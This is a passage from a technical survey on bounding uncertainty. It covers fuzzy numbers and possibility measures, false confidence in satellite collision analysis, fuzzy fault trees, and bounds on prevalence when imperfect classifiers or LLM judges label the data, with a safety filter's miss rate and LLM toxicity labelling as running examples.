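People who know a system well often have a best guess rather than an average. Suppose the filter's operator still trusts the limits of 0.1% and 0.5% on prevalence and 2% and 8% on the miss rate, and thinks the most plausible values are 0.2% and 4%. A *fuzzy number* can represent this. Its membership function gives every value a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. In a triangular fuzzy number, the degree rises linearly from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the best guess, then falls linearly to 0 at the upper limit. A prevalence of 0.35% is halfway between 0.2% and 0.5%, so it has degree 0.5.

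The *alpha-cut* at degree α is the set of values whose degree is at least α. For a triangle, each cut is an interval that contains all the cuts at higher degrees. By convention, the cut at degree 0 is the whole range between the limits.

Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, also gave a rule for calculating with them, the *extension principle*. To find the degree of an outcome, an analyst considers every combination of inputs that produces it. Each combination gets the degree of its least possible input, and the outcome gets the highest degree of any combination:

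degree of *y* = max of min(degree of prevalence, degree of miss rate), over all pairs that give *y* misses

It is easier to apply the formula to each alpha-cut separately, which *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) proves is valid when the formula is continuous. If the output never falls when an input rises, the formula only has to be evaluated at the endpoints of each cut, as in interval arithmetic.

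| Degree | Prevalence | Miss rate | Misses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.15% to 0.35% | 3% to 6% | 45 to 210 |
| 0 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 2% to 8% | 20 to 400 |

The result is not a triangle. A triangle with corners at 20, 80 and 400 would give 50 to 240 at degree 0.5. Analysts often use such a triangle for convenience, but Dang and colleagues warn that it generally overestimates the risk by an unknown amount.

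### Possibility and necessity

The *possibility* of a claim is the highest degree assigned to any value that makes the claim true. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the possibility that the claim is false. *Asymptotic efficiency of inferential models and a possibilistic Bernstein–von Mises theorem* (2024) notes that an analyst finds a probability by integrating a density, but finds a possibility by optimising.

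For the requirement of at most 250 misses, the operator needs the degree α at which the upper end of the cut, 400 − 440α + 120α², equals 250, which is α = 0.38. The claim "more than 250 misses" therefore has a possibility of 0.38, and "at most 250" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.62. With no information beyond the limits, both claims would have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. Probability can't represent a lack of information this way, because the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1.

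### What a degree can mean

A degree may be only a graded judgement, which Dang and colleagues describe as how much someone trusts that a quantity has a given value. In this case, only the interval at degree 0 is guaranteed, and only if its ends are real limits. The operator can add that the count is between 45 and 210 if both inputs are inside their cuts at degree 0.5, but can't infer from the 0.5 how often they will be.

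A degree can also be an upper limit on probability, so that each input lies inside its cut at degree α with a probability of at least 1 − α. This stronger claim needs evidence, such as records of past months. For a single input, the extension principle carries this guarantee over to the output. With two inputs, the guarantee also depends on how the inputs are related. If each is inside its cut at degree 0.5 in at least half of months, both are inside in at least 25% of months if they are independent, but possibly in none if they are dependent.

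At the highest values these degrees of possibility allow, the number of harmful requests is spread evenly between 2,000 and 5,000, and the miss rate is spread evenly between 4% and 8%. The chance of exceeding the requirement then depends on how the two combine.

| Dependence between harmful requests and miss rate | Largest chance of more than 250 misses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 27% |
| Both rise and fall together | 38% |
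| Anything possible | 63% |

The extension principle's 0.38 is a safe limit for this claim if the inputs are independent, but not if their dependence is unknown. *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures* (2011) gives a general correction for independent inputs, which replaces each degree π with 1 − (1 − π)*ⁿ* for *n* inputs before taking the minimum. This raises 0.38 to 0.62, which is much looser than 27% because the correction has to hold for every claim about the inputs, not just this one.

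Finally, the cuts can be nested confidence intervals, where the cut at degree α is the interval with confidence 1 − α. For the earlier sample of 10 misses in 230 harmful requests, the Clopper–Pearson intervals for the miss rate are 2.1% to 7.9% at degree 0.05, 3.4% to 5.6% at degree 0.5 and 4.2% to 4.6% at degree 1. Under repeated sampling, the cut at degree α contains the true rate in at least a fraction 1 − α of samples, whatever that rate is.

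*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) shows that the extension principle preserves this guarantee when one fuzzy number describes all the inputs jointly. If the operator has a separate stack for each of two inputs, the confidence that both inputs are inside their cuts is (1 − α)² if the samples are independent and at least 1 − 2α otherwise.

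### False confidence and satellite collisions

The best-known case for possibility over probability comes from satellite tracking. Poor tracking can make the computed probability of a collision low, as an earlier section described. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulate two objects on course for a direct hit. The objects collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the predicted position has a standard error of 100 metres in each direction. In 2% of 10,000 simulated predictions, the computed probability of collision was below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. Someone who took that threshold as the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

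Worse tracking makes this more likely. If *R* is the collision distance, *σ* is a much larger standard error and *d* is the predicted miss distance, then

computed probability ≈ *R*²/(2*σ*²) × exp(−*d*²/(2*σ*²))

For objects that will collide, the exponential term is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the share of dismissed collisions is easy to calculate.

| Standard error of the prediction | Highest probability the formula can give | Direct hits dismissed |
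|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 0.5% | 2% |
| 300 metres | 0.056% | 18% |
| 500 metres | 0.02% | 50% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.005% | 100% |

With an error of one kilometre, even a prediction of a perfect hit would not raise the alarm.

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that this is a special case of a wider problem. Its theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown quantity. Whatever the true value, and for any confidence level and any share of possible data sets, both below 100%, there is a false claim to which the method gives at least that confidence in at least that share of data sets.

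*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) explains that the proof uses a small neighbourhood of the true value. The claim that the quantity lies outside this neighbourhood is false, but it gets a high probability because the neighbourhood is too small to contain much probability. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is 4% and the operator sees 10 misses in 230. With a uniform prior, Bayesian analysis gives a probability of about 97% to the false claim that the rate is not between 3.95% and 4.05%.

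Nobody is likely to act on that claim, and Carmichael and Williams agree that the existence of such claims need not matter in practice. They find the worst cases in nonlinear functions of several unknowns. In one simulation, the unknown was a product of two quantities, each estimated from a single observation. The product's true value was 10, but an interval more than 12 wide around it got no more than half the probability in essentially every data set.

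Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, finds that the vulnerable claims are roughly those whose opposite is a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The positions that cause a collision form a disc, which is convex, so "no collision" is vulnerable. So is "at most 250 misses", because the pairs of prevalence and miss rate that give more than 250 also form a convex set. This fits the earlier example, in which the operator knew less about the filter and calculated a lower chance of many misses.

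A stack of confidence intervals avoids false confidence. The operator can give a claim a necessity of 0.95 only if every value that contradicts it has a degree of possibility of at most 0.05. If the claim is false, the true value is one of those values, and it gets a degree that low in at most 5% of samples.

The intervals must be nested as well as accurate. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) proposed keeping a probability distribution but calibrating it so that statements such as "the distance is at most *d*" are correct as often as stated. In their example, two satellites collide if they pass within 2 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, the predicted distance is 5 and the standard error is 2.5. The Bayesian probability of collision is just under 5%, while the calibrated distribution gives 22%.

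In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied that this works only for one-sided claims. When the true distance was 2, the calibrated distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They recommend converting the distribution *C* into degrees of possibility, with each distance *d* assigned 1 − |2*C*(*d*) − 1|. In Cunen and colleagues' example, the possibility of a collision is then 0.44, so the necessity of "no collision" is only 0.56, which would offer an operator little reassurance.

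### Replies in defence of probability

A Bayesian can reply that the theorem applies the wrong test. The theorem describes what happens over many data sets when the true value is fixed, while a satellite operator has one data set and wants to know how often encounters like this one end in a collision. If the prior matches the real frequency of close approaches, 0.005% of the encounters with a computed probability of 0.005% will be collisions. In the comments on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, one reader compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would rightly have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle.

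Another reply is that the problem lies in the prior. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the usual collision probability is Bayesian only if one assumes beforehand that every relative position in an infinite plane is equally likely. They outline how to estimate a more realistic prior from past encounters, but they prefer to test whether the data are compatible with a small miss distance. They report that these tests give a better trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms.

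Cunen and colleagues, who are not defending Bayesian methods, note that experienced satellite operators use a high computed collision probability to identify dangerous encounters but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

Avoiding false confidence also leads to unnecessary satellite manoeuvres. Balch and colleagues' remedy, which the forum post quotes, is to draw a region of confidence 1 − α around each object and move a satellite whenever the regions overlap. This caps the long-run rate of collisions at 2α. Under Carpenter and colleagues' test with α = 1 in 10,000, an operator would have to respond to any predicted miss of less than about 440 metres if the error were 100 metres, or about 4.3 kilometres if it were one kilometre, and nearly all of these manoeuvres would be unnecessary.

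The Bayesian reply is strong when there is a good record of past cases. A filter's operator usually has no good record of past monthly miss rates, and attackers can change the rate deliberately, so the argument for possibility seems stronger in the filter's case. But that argument supports only degrees of possibility that come with a coverage guarantee, and the operator's hand-drawn triangles don't have one.

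### Choosing the shape

The main objection to fuzzy methods is that analysts usually choose the membership function rather than measure it. In fuzzy studies of equipment failure, experts often describe a risk in words such as "very low" or "medium", and the analyst assigns a fuzzy number to each term. Dang and colleagues gave each failure probability a triangular membership function extending 20% either way.

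Choosing a shape can matter as much as choosing a probability distribution. All the shapes below have the same limits, and the first three give a degree of 1 only to the operator's best guesses.

| Shape of both inputs | Possibility of more than 250 misses |
|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.38 |
| Triangle with every degree squared | 0.14 |
| Triangle with the square root of every degree | 0.62 |
| Degree 1 from 0.15% to 0.35% and from 3% to 6%, with straight sides | 0.76 |
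| Degree 1 everywhere between the limits | 1 |

The operator gave no reason to prefer the triangle to its square, so reading "possibility 0.38" as a finding about the filter repeats the mistake of the manager who believed the 6% from the uniform distributions.

The best defence is that the shape can come from data. The sample and the method of calculating the intervals determine the shape of a stack of confidence intervals. Comparing a guessed shape with the stack can also show that the guess is poor. For a miss rate of 7%, the operator's triangle gives a degree of possibility of 0.25, while the stack from the sample of 230 gives about 0.14. At 8% the triangle gives 0 but the stack gives slightly less than 0.05, so the triangle rules out a value that the evidence only makes doubtful.

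An analyst who has no data can still defend the nested intervals without defending the degrees assigned to them. Squaring every degree relabels the intervals without changing them. Whatever the labels, the operator can correctly say that a prevalence of 0.15% to 0.35% and a miss rate of 3% to 6% imply 45 to 210 misses. A report that lists several such intervals is useful as long as nobody compares its degrees with those in another expert's report.

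### Fuzzy fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of how small failures combine to make a system fail. Engineers use these trees for nuclear power plants, aeroplanes and self-driving cars. At an AND gate, failure requires every input to fail, and at an OR gate one is enough. In Dang and colleagues' example, a road trip fails if the phone and the car both fail, and the car fails if either its engine or its battery does. With failure probabilities of 0.8 for the phone and 0.1 and 0.4 for the two car parts, the trip fails with probability

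0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.368

In a fuzzy fault tree, these probabilities are fuzzy numbers. If 0.5 is also a possible failure probability for the phone, with a degree of possibility of 0.7, then a trip failure probability of 0.23 has degree 0.7. Engineers have drawn fuzzy fault trees since the 1980s, but Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, knew of no earlier version that rigorously defined the result.

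The 2025 paper gives a simple way to calculate it. A component that becomes less reliable never makes the whole system more reliable, so the calculation needs only the two ends of each cut. An analyst who wants *N* cuts runs ordinary fault-tree software 2*N* times, once for each end. On 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, ten cuts took less than three seconds per tree. The trees contained no learned components, and the experiments measured computing time rather than the quality of any decision.

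The method could also apply to classifiers. The earlier pair of filters miss 5% and 10% of harmful requests, and an AND gate combines these rates to give the rate at which both filters miss. Triangular fuzzy numbers that extend 20% of each rate in either direction cover 4% to 6% and 8% to 12%, so the tree gives a joint miss rate of 0.32% to 0.72%. But the gate assumes that the two misses are independent, and without that assumption the joint rate could be as high as 6%. Making the inputs fuzzy doesn't correct this. The analyst would have to add a separate event for requests that both filters fail to recognise, and someone would have to measure how common such requests are.

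### Whether the degrees change the decision

The plain interval of 20 to 400 misses doesn't show whether the filter meets its requirement of at most 250. If the requirement applies to every month, the fuzzy calculation doesn't show this either, because its interval at degree 0 is also 20 to 400. With confidence intervals, the operator has to choose a confidence level and then decide using the one ordinary interval at that level.

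The degrees can change the decision if the requirement allows some exceptions. Suppose the people responsible accept more than 250 misses in at most one month out of three. The interval alone can't show that the filter meets this standard, since it allows 400 misses every month. If the degrees are justified upper limits on probability and the inputs are independent, the chance of more than 250 misses in a month is at most 27%, so the filter passes. Without independence the limit is 63%, so we still can't tell whether it passes.

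The operator can also use the cuts to set targets for testing. The cut at degree 0.38 reaches 250 misses with a prevalence of 0.386% and a miss rate of 6.5%, so the filter meets its requirement if new evidence shows that neither rate is higher. This use of nested intervals doesn't require degrees, and it is the basis of info-gap analysis, which a later section covers.

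## Bounding how common something is when an imperfect classifier does the counting

The running example assumes that between 0.1% and 0.5% of requests are harmful. An operator can't establish those limits just by counting what the filter flags, because the filter misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless ones. Researchers face the same problem when they use language models to count toxic texts or wrong answers. Many of them ask several models, or ask one model several times, and hope that the mistakes cancel out. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that unless the analyst puts limits on the models' errors, every prevalence from 0 to 1 is consistent with their labels, however many models are used.

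### Why votes alone can't bound prevalence

Suppose three models vote on whether each text in a collection is toxic. Write *θ* for the true share of toxic texts and *p*(*u*) for the share of all texts that get a voting pattern *u*, such as yes, yes, no. Let *q*₁(*u*) be the share of toxic texts that get this pattern and *q*₀(*u*) the share of non-toxic texts that get it. Then

*p*(*u*) = *θq*₁(*u*) + (1 − *θ*)*q*₀(*u*)

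The analyst sees only *p*. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ both equal *p*, the right-hand side is *θp*(*u*) + (1 − *θ*)*p*(*u*), which equals *p*(*u*) for every *θ* from 0 to 1.

The proof works because the analyst hasn't ruled out models whose votes are distributed the same way on toxic and non-toxic texts. For example, all three models might detect only swear words, which might be equally common in both. The models would then agree almost perfectly, but their votes would have nothing to do with toxicity.

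Chen and colleagues show that a method whose 95% intervals are valid for every possible pattern of errors must return the full range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, however large the sample.

Assuming that toxic texts tend to get at least as many votes as non-toxic ones doesn't narrow the range, because *q*₁ = *q*₀ is still allowed. Assuming that they get strictly more hardly helps, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. Setting a minimum difference does help. Suppose texts average 1.3 votes out of three, and the analyst can show that toxic texts average at least 1.6 and non-toxic texts at most 1.0. Prevalence must then be between 15% and 81%.

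Another solution is to estimate raters' error rates from their agreement with each other, as Dawid and Skene showed in 1979. This method usually assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true label. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption because language models share training data and methods, and the studies of shared errors in an earlier section support that decision.

### Bounds from lower limits on sensitivity and specificity

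Suppose a model flags a share *m* of the texts, its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*. It flags at least a share *a* of the toxic texts, so *m* ≥ *aθ*. It flags at most all the toxic texts and a share 1 − *b* of the others, so *m* ≤ *θ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *θ*). Rearranging these gives

(*m* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ *θ* ≤ *m*/*a*

with the lower end replaced by 0 if it is negative and the upper end by 1 if it is above 1. The upper end describes a model that misses as many toxic texts as its limit allows and raises no false alarms. The lower end describes the opposite. Both are possible, so the bound is sharp.

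Chen and colleagues try this on 1,000 texts for which experts had settled the true labels; 65.0% of the texts were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. The Clopper–Pearson lower limits on these rates are 75.5% and 82.3%, so the bound runs from (0.562 + 0.823 − 1)/0.823 = 0.468 to 0.562/0.755 = 0.744. This range contains the true value, but it also includes values below 50%, so it doesn't show whether most of the texts are toxic.

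The range for prevalence is 0.351 to 0.785 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.105 to 0.906 with Claude-2. Prevalence must lie in all three models' ranges, but GPT-4's range is inside the other two, so the weaker models don't narrow the bounds.

The inequalities belong to a line of work that Chen and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski on corrupted data. In the simplest case, the analyst knows only that at most a share *α* of the labels are wrong, so the true share is within *α* of the observed one. GPT-4 mislabelled 17.8% of the texts, which would put the true share between 0.384 and 0.740. In 2008, Francesca Molinari extended this approach to limits on each kind of misclassification. Chen and colleagues add an account of which votes an analyst needs to keep and when the resulting bounds are sharp, but they don't claim that their impossibility result is new mathematics.

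### What vote counts lose

Many researchers record only how many models voted yes. If the analyst has only the average positive rate of the three models and the averages of their lower limits, the bound widens from 0.468–0.744 to 0.308–0.788. Chen and colleagues conclude that analysts should store each model's vote.

Based on their published counts, most of this loss seems to come from averaging the limits, not from counting. An analyst could use the same labelled texts to treat "at least one vote" and "at least two votes" as two classifiers and set Clopper–Pearson limits on each.

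| What the analyst keeps | Limits used | Bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's votes | Separate limits for each model | 0.468 to 0.744 |
| Vote counts | Average of the models' limits | 0.308 to 0.788 |
| Vote counts | Limits for "at least one" and "at least two" votes | about 0.48 to 0.75 |

Each model's vote is still worth storing separately. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but not Claude-2, flagged 25.0% of the texts, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, but not GPT-4, flagged only 1.0%. Storing only the number of votes would merge these groups, although agreement that includes the most accurate model is probably better evidence of toxicity.

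The yes counts for individual items also contain more information than their average. Chen and colleagues simulate one model that answers five versions of the same question about each item, with a true prevalence of 0.65. Each item's score is its share of yes answers, and the scores average 0.568. If true cases average at least 0.7 and other cases at most 0.3, the formula above bounds the prevalence between 0.383 and 0.812.

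The full distribution of scores rules out some of these values. If 80% of items in the simulation were true cases, their average score would be at most 0.69, the average of the top-scoring 80%. That is below the minimum of 0.7. If only 40% were true cases, the other 60% would average at least 0.345, which is above the maximum of 0.3. Repeating this check for every possible prevalence narrows the bound to 0.479–0.784 and only requires sorting the items by score.

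### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists often want a single estimate of prevalence from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. If a classifier has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share it flags is *m* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*), and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*m* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

For GPT-4 this is 0.433/0.666 = 0.650. The match with the true prevalence isn't evidence that the method works, because the error rates come from the same 1,000 texts.

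The lower bound above comes from setting sensitivity to 100% and specificity to its lower limit in this formula, and the upper bound comes from setting specificity to 100% and sensitivity to its lower limit. But the labelled texts also give upper limits for GPT-4 of about 83.2% on sensitivity and 91.1% on specificity, at the same confidence level as the lower limits. Using all four limits, the lowest prevalence is 0.385/0.655 = 0.59 and the highest is 0.473/0.666 = 0.71. This makes the bound less than half as wide without any more labelling.

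Lower limits may still be easier to defend in a new collection. If the new collection's toxic texts are more blatant than those in the sample, GPT-4's sensitivity could exceed 83.2%, and the lower limit of 75.5% would still hold.

The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is the share of true cases that a classifier flags minus the share of other cases that it flags. Errors in the inputs therefore have a large effect when *J* is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's large-sample distribution, assuming that *J* isn't zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers an automated judge that detects only 18% to 22% of the defect patterns in an AI agent's work. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact sensitivity and on a specificity that the paper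 assumes. The paper treats this as an order-of-magnitude illustration because it measured sensitivity per defect pattern, while the correction requires sensitivity per conversation turn.

For rare events, the false-alarm rate matters most. Suppose the safety filter flags 1.5% of requests and, as before, its sensitivity is between 92% and 98% and its false-alarm rate is between 1% and 3%. The highest possible prevalence is (0.015 − 0.01)/(0.92 − 0.01) = 0.55%. The lowest is 0, since false alarms could account for every flag. The operator therefore can't get the lower limit of 0.1% from the filter's count.

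The formula can also give a negative prevalence, which happens when the share of positive results is below the false-alarm rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). This is a particular risk when specificity is estimated from few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended films and products exist in a catalogue, the specificity for films was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

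### When the limits apply to a new collection

Precision, the share of flagged items that are true cases, is an unreliable basis for a correction because it changes with how common true cases are. In the toxicity sample, 92.0% of the texts that GPT-4 flagged were toxic, as were 30.4% of the texts it didn't flag. Suppose a new collection is only 10% toxic and GPT-4's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. GPT-4 then flags 19.5% of the texts, and applying the old percentages gives an estimate of 0.195 × 92.0% + 0.805 × 30.4% = 42%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 10%.

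In *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*, Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman explain that precision changes with the class shares because it is calculated from items of both classes, while sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from only one. In their tests on six public datasets, the sensitivity-based method was unbiased when class shares changed, but its estimates varied more. They warn that on small datasets this variation can be worse than the original bias.

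A classifier's error rates can change when the cases within a class change, as with the filter's miss rate earlier. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that corrections that assume fixed error rates then become biased, and that the bias grows with the size of the change. They recommend multicalibration, which adjusts a classifier's scores until they are accurate for many kinds of input, not only on average. This greatly reduced the bias when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. But the labelled data must cover the features on which the new population differs.

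Every method assumes that something stays the same, and Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, recommend choosing a method based on what that is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measures GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applies them to 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the error rates are constant.

The analyst also has to weight the labelled items in the same way as the outcome. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the posts that break a platform's rules, but those posts get 40% of all views of rule-breaking posts. Its sensitivity is 95% when every post counts equally but 60% when posts are weighted by views, and an estimate of how often users see rule-breaking posts has to use the 60% figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore draws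 and weights its validation items in the same way as its main sample.

Past decisions can also determine which items have labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the example of a lender that never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An operator whose staff review only flagged requests has the same problem, because no one labels the requests the filter misses.

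A limit on how much the rate of harm differs between flagged and unflagged requests can narrow the bounds on prevalence. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses a similar limit for early COVID-19, when people with symptoms were more likely to get a test. Suppose reviewers find that 3,000 of the filter's 15,000 flagged requests are harmful, a rate of 20%. If an unflagged request is at most a hundredth as likely to be harmful as a flagged one, at most 0.2% of the other 985,000 are harmful. Prevalence is then between 0.3% and 0.5%. The operator would still need evidence for the factor of a hundred, such as a random audit of unflagged requests.

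The reference labels used to measure a classifier's sensitivity and specificity may be wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible values of sensitivity and specificity are then linked. Bounding each one separately makes the bound on prevalence wider than necessary.

### Error limits that the data contradict

Classifiers' votes sometimes show that the assumed limits on their error rates are wrong. Suppose one model flags 15% of a set of texts and another flags 40% of the same set. If both have a sensitivity of at least 80%, and their specificities are at least 95% and 90% respectively, the first model's result implies a prevalence of 11% to 19% and the second's implies 33% to 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the assumed limits is wrong.

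Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a test that allows for chance. They find the distribution of votes that fits the limits and is closest to the observed one, measuring distance by the largest gap for any voting pattern. They reject the limits if this gap exceeds

√(ln(2*k*/*α*)/(2*N*))

where *k* is the number of possible patterns, *N* is the number of items and *α* is the accepted chance of a false rejection. With 1,000 texts, eight patterns and *α* = 5%, the gap has to exceed 5.4 percentage points.

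The toxicity data include 1,000 labelled texts and a training set of 28,194 texts for which only the vote counts are available. Chen and colleagues apply the average error rates from the labelled texts to the training set and get a prevalence of 0.554 to 1. But all three models flagged 44.4% of the training texts, while in the labelled sample they all flagged only 26.2% of the toxic texts and 4.3% of the others. If those rates held in the training set, all three models could flag at most 26.2% of its texts, whatever the prevalence. Raising that limit to about 30% to allow for sampling error still leaves a gap of 14 points, and the test's tolerance is only one point for a set this large.

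The models must therefore have voted differently on the training texts. The lower limit of 0.554 may still be right if they detected more of the toxic texts, but it may be too high if they raised more false alarms. The bound does not reveal this problem because it uses only lower limits on average sensitivity and specificity, and the training counts are compatible with those limits.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the limits are right. For a single model with yes-or-no answers, lower limits on sensitivity and specificity always pass, because a perfect model could have given the same answers. The test can detect more errors in the limits if the analyst also has upper limits, several models or graded scores.

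### Comparisons and regression coefficients

A comparison of two groups can rank them in the wrong order, even after correction, if the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose a language model judges answers from two systems. System A is right 70% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% on its answers. System B is right 75% of the time, and the judge has the same specificity on its answers but a sensitivity of only 70%. The judge approves 62% of A's answers and 57.5% of B's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on A gives 70% for A and 62.5% for B, although B is right more often.

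Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this on real biology exam questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from the other. Sharing error rates between the models led to a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and checking that the difference is small before sharing the rates, but this requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to save. Computing separate bounds for each model avoids the assumption that their error rates are the same, but if the bounds overlap, the researcher can't tell which model is better.

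Errors in a variable can also distort a regression. Suppose toxic texts get 10 replies on average and non-toxic texts get 9, with 100 texts of each kind. A classifier flags no non-toxic texts but misses 20 toxic ones, which average 30 replies. The 80 flagged texts then average 5 replies and the 120 unflagged ones average 12.5. A regression on the classifier's labels would show toxic texts getting 7.5 fewer replies than non-toxic texts, although they actually get one more.

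Chen and colleagues bound the true difference without assuming that errors are unrelated to replies. If *V* is the number of replies and *X* is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for others, the difference is

(E[*VX*] − *θ*E[*V*])/(*θ*(1 − *θ*))

where E means the average over all texts. The analyst observes E[*V*] but not *θ* or E[*VX*]. Both depend on the unknown probability that a text with given votes and replies is toxic. A computer can search over all such probabilities that fit the error limits and find the smallest and largest difference. Bounding *θ* and E[*VX*] separately gives a valid but wider range, for the same reason that interval arithmetic does when a quantity appears twice. The method extends to regressions with other variables, and the range narrows if the analyst has error limits for each subgroup.

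Economists often use a difference-in-differences study to measure the effect of a policy. They compare the change in places that adopted it with the change in places that didn't, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed equally. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-Differences Models*, examine what happens when researchers don't know for certain who adopted the policy. The study then measures

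(effect on correctly identified adopters × share of the "adopters" that are correct) − (effect on missed adopters × their share of the "non-adopters")

The minus sign appears because the missed adopters are in the comparison group. Suppose 100 online forums adopt a rule, and a classifier finds 70 of them, where the rule raises activity by 10 points. It misses the other 30, where the rule raises activity by 40 points. These 30 make up half of the comparison group, and the other half is 30 forums without the rule. The true average effect on adopters is 19 points, but the study measures 10 − 40 × 0.5 = −10.

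If the average effect is the same for found and missed adopters, and the share of wrong labels among the "adopters" plus the share among the "non-adopters" is less than 1, the errors only shrink the estimate. The estimate is then the true effect multiplied by 1 minus the sum of those two shares. If the shares are at most 10% and 20%, a measured effect of 7 points means a true effect between 7 and 10 points. Denteh and Kédagni recommend reporting such a range for several plausible error rates. They criticise earlier studies that treated shrinkage as the only danger.

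Outside data can bound the error rate. Ban, Kédagni and Acerenza (2021), in *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment*, cite a finding that more than a third of US Census respondents who claimed a professional degree didn't have one. They also point out that the share of wrong labels is at least the difference between the true and recorded shares. If university records show that 30% of people have a degree but 36% say they do, at least 6% of the answers are wrong.

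### Corrections for language-model judges

Several recent methods use labelled data to estimate the errors instead of only bounding them, which gives a narrower answer. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that a language model's labels alone aren't enough for valid estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. The table shows what different assumptions imply if GPT-4 flags 56.2% of a very large new collection.

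| What the analyst assumes about GPT-4 in the new collection | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 |
| The lower limits on sensitivity and specificity still hold | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| Both rates are within 5 points of their lower and upper limits | 0.51 to 0.79 |
| The lower and upper limits still hold | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Both rates are exactly as in the labelled sample's population, with Lee and colleagues' type of interval | 0.61 to 0.69 |

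The last row is slightly narrower than the one above it because sampling errors in the two rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. Both rows assume that GPT-4's error rates carry over to the new collection. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains unbiased when the new collection has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers. Fiedler points out that this holds only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, and Linder and colleagues' results show how easily that condition fails. A bound can allow for this failure, as in the third row, but someone still has to justify the 5 points.

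PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, avoids the problem by using labels from the collection itself. It starts with the share of true cases among the labelled items, then adds a multiple of the judge's positive rate on all items minus its positive rate on the labelled ones. In Fiedler's simulations, it remained reliable when the judge's accuracy differed between models, while the correction using shared error rates became worse than no correction.

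If an analyst can label 1,000 random texts from the new collection and 65% are toxic, the human labels alone give a range of 62% to 68%. Adding GPT-4's votes with PPI++ would reduce the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 2.3. Labeling a new sample is much better than using any bound based on old labels, and it doesn't assume that error rates stay the same in the new collection. Bounds are more useful when nobody can label a random sample of the new collection, or when true cases are very rare. For example, a random sample of 1,000 requests to the safety filter would contain only one to five harmful ones on average.

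## How much true reward a policy can lose when it is optimised against a reward model

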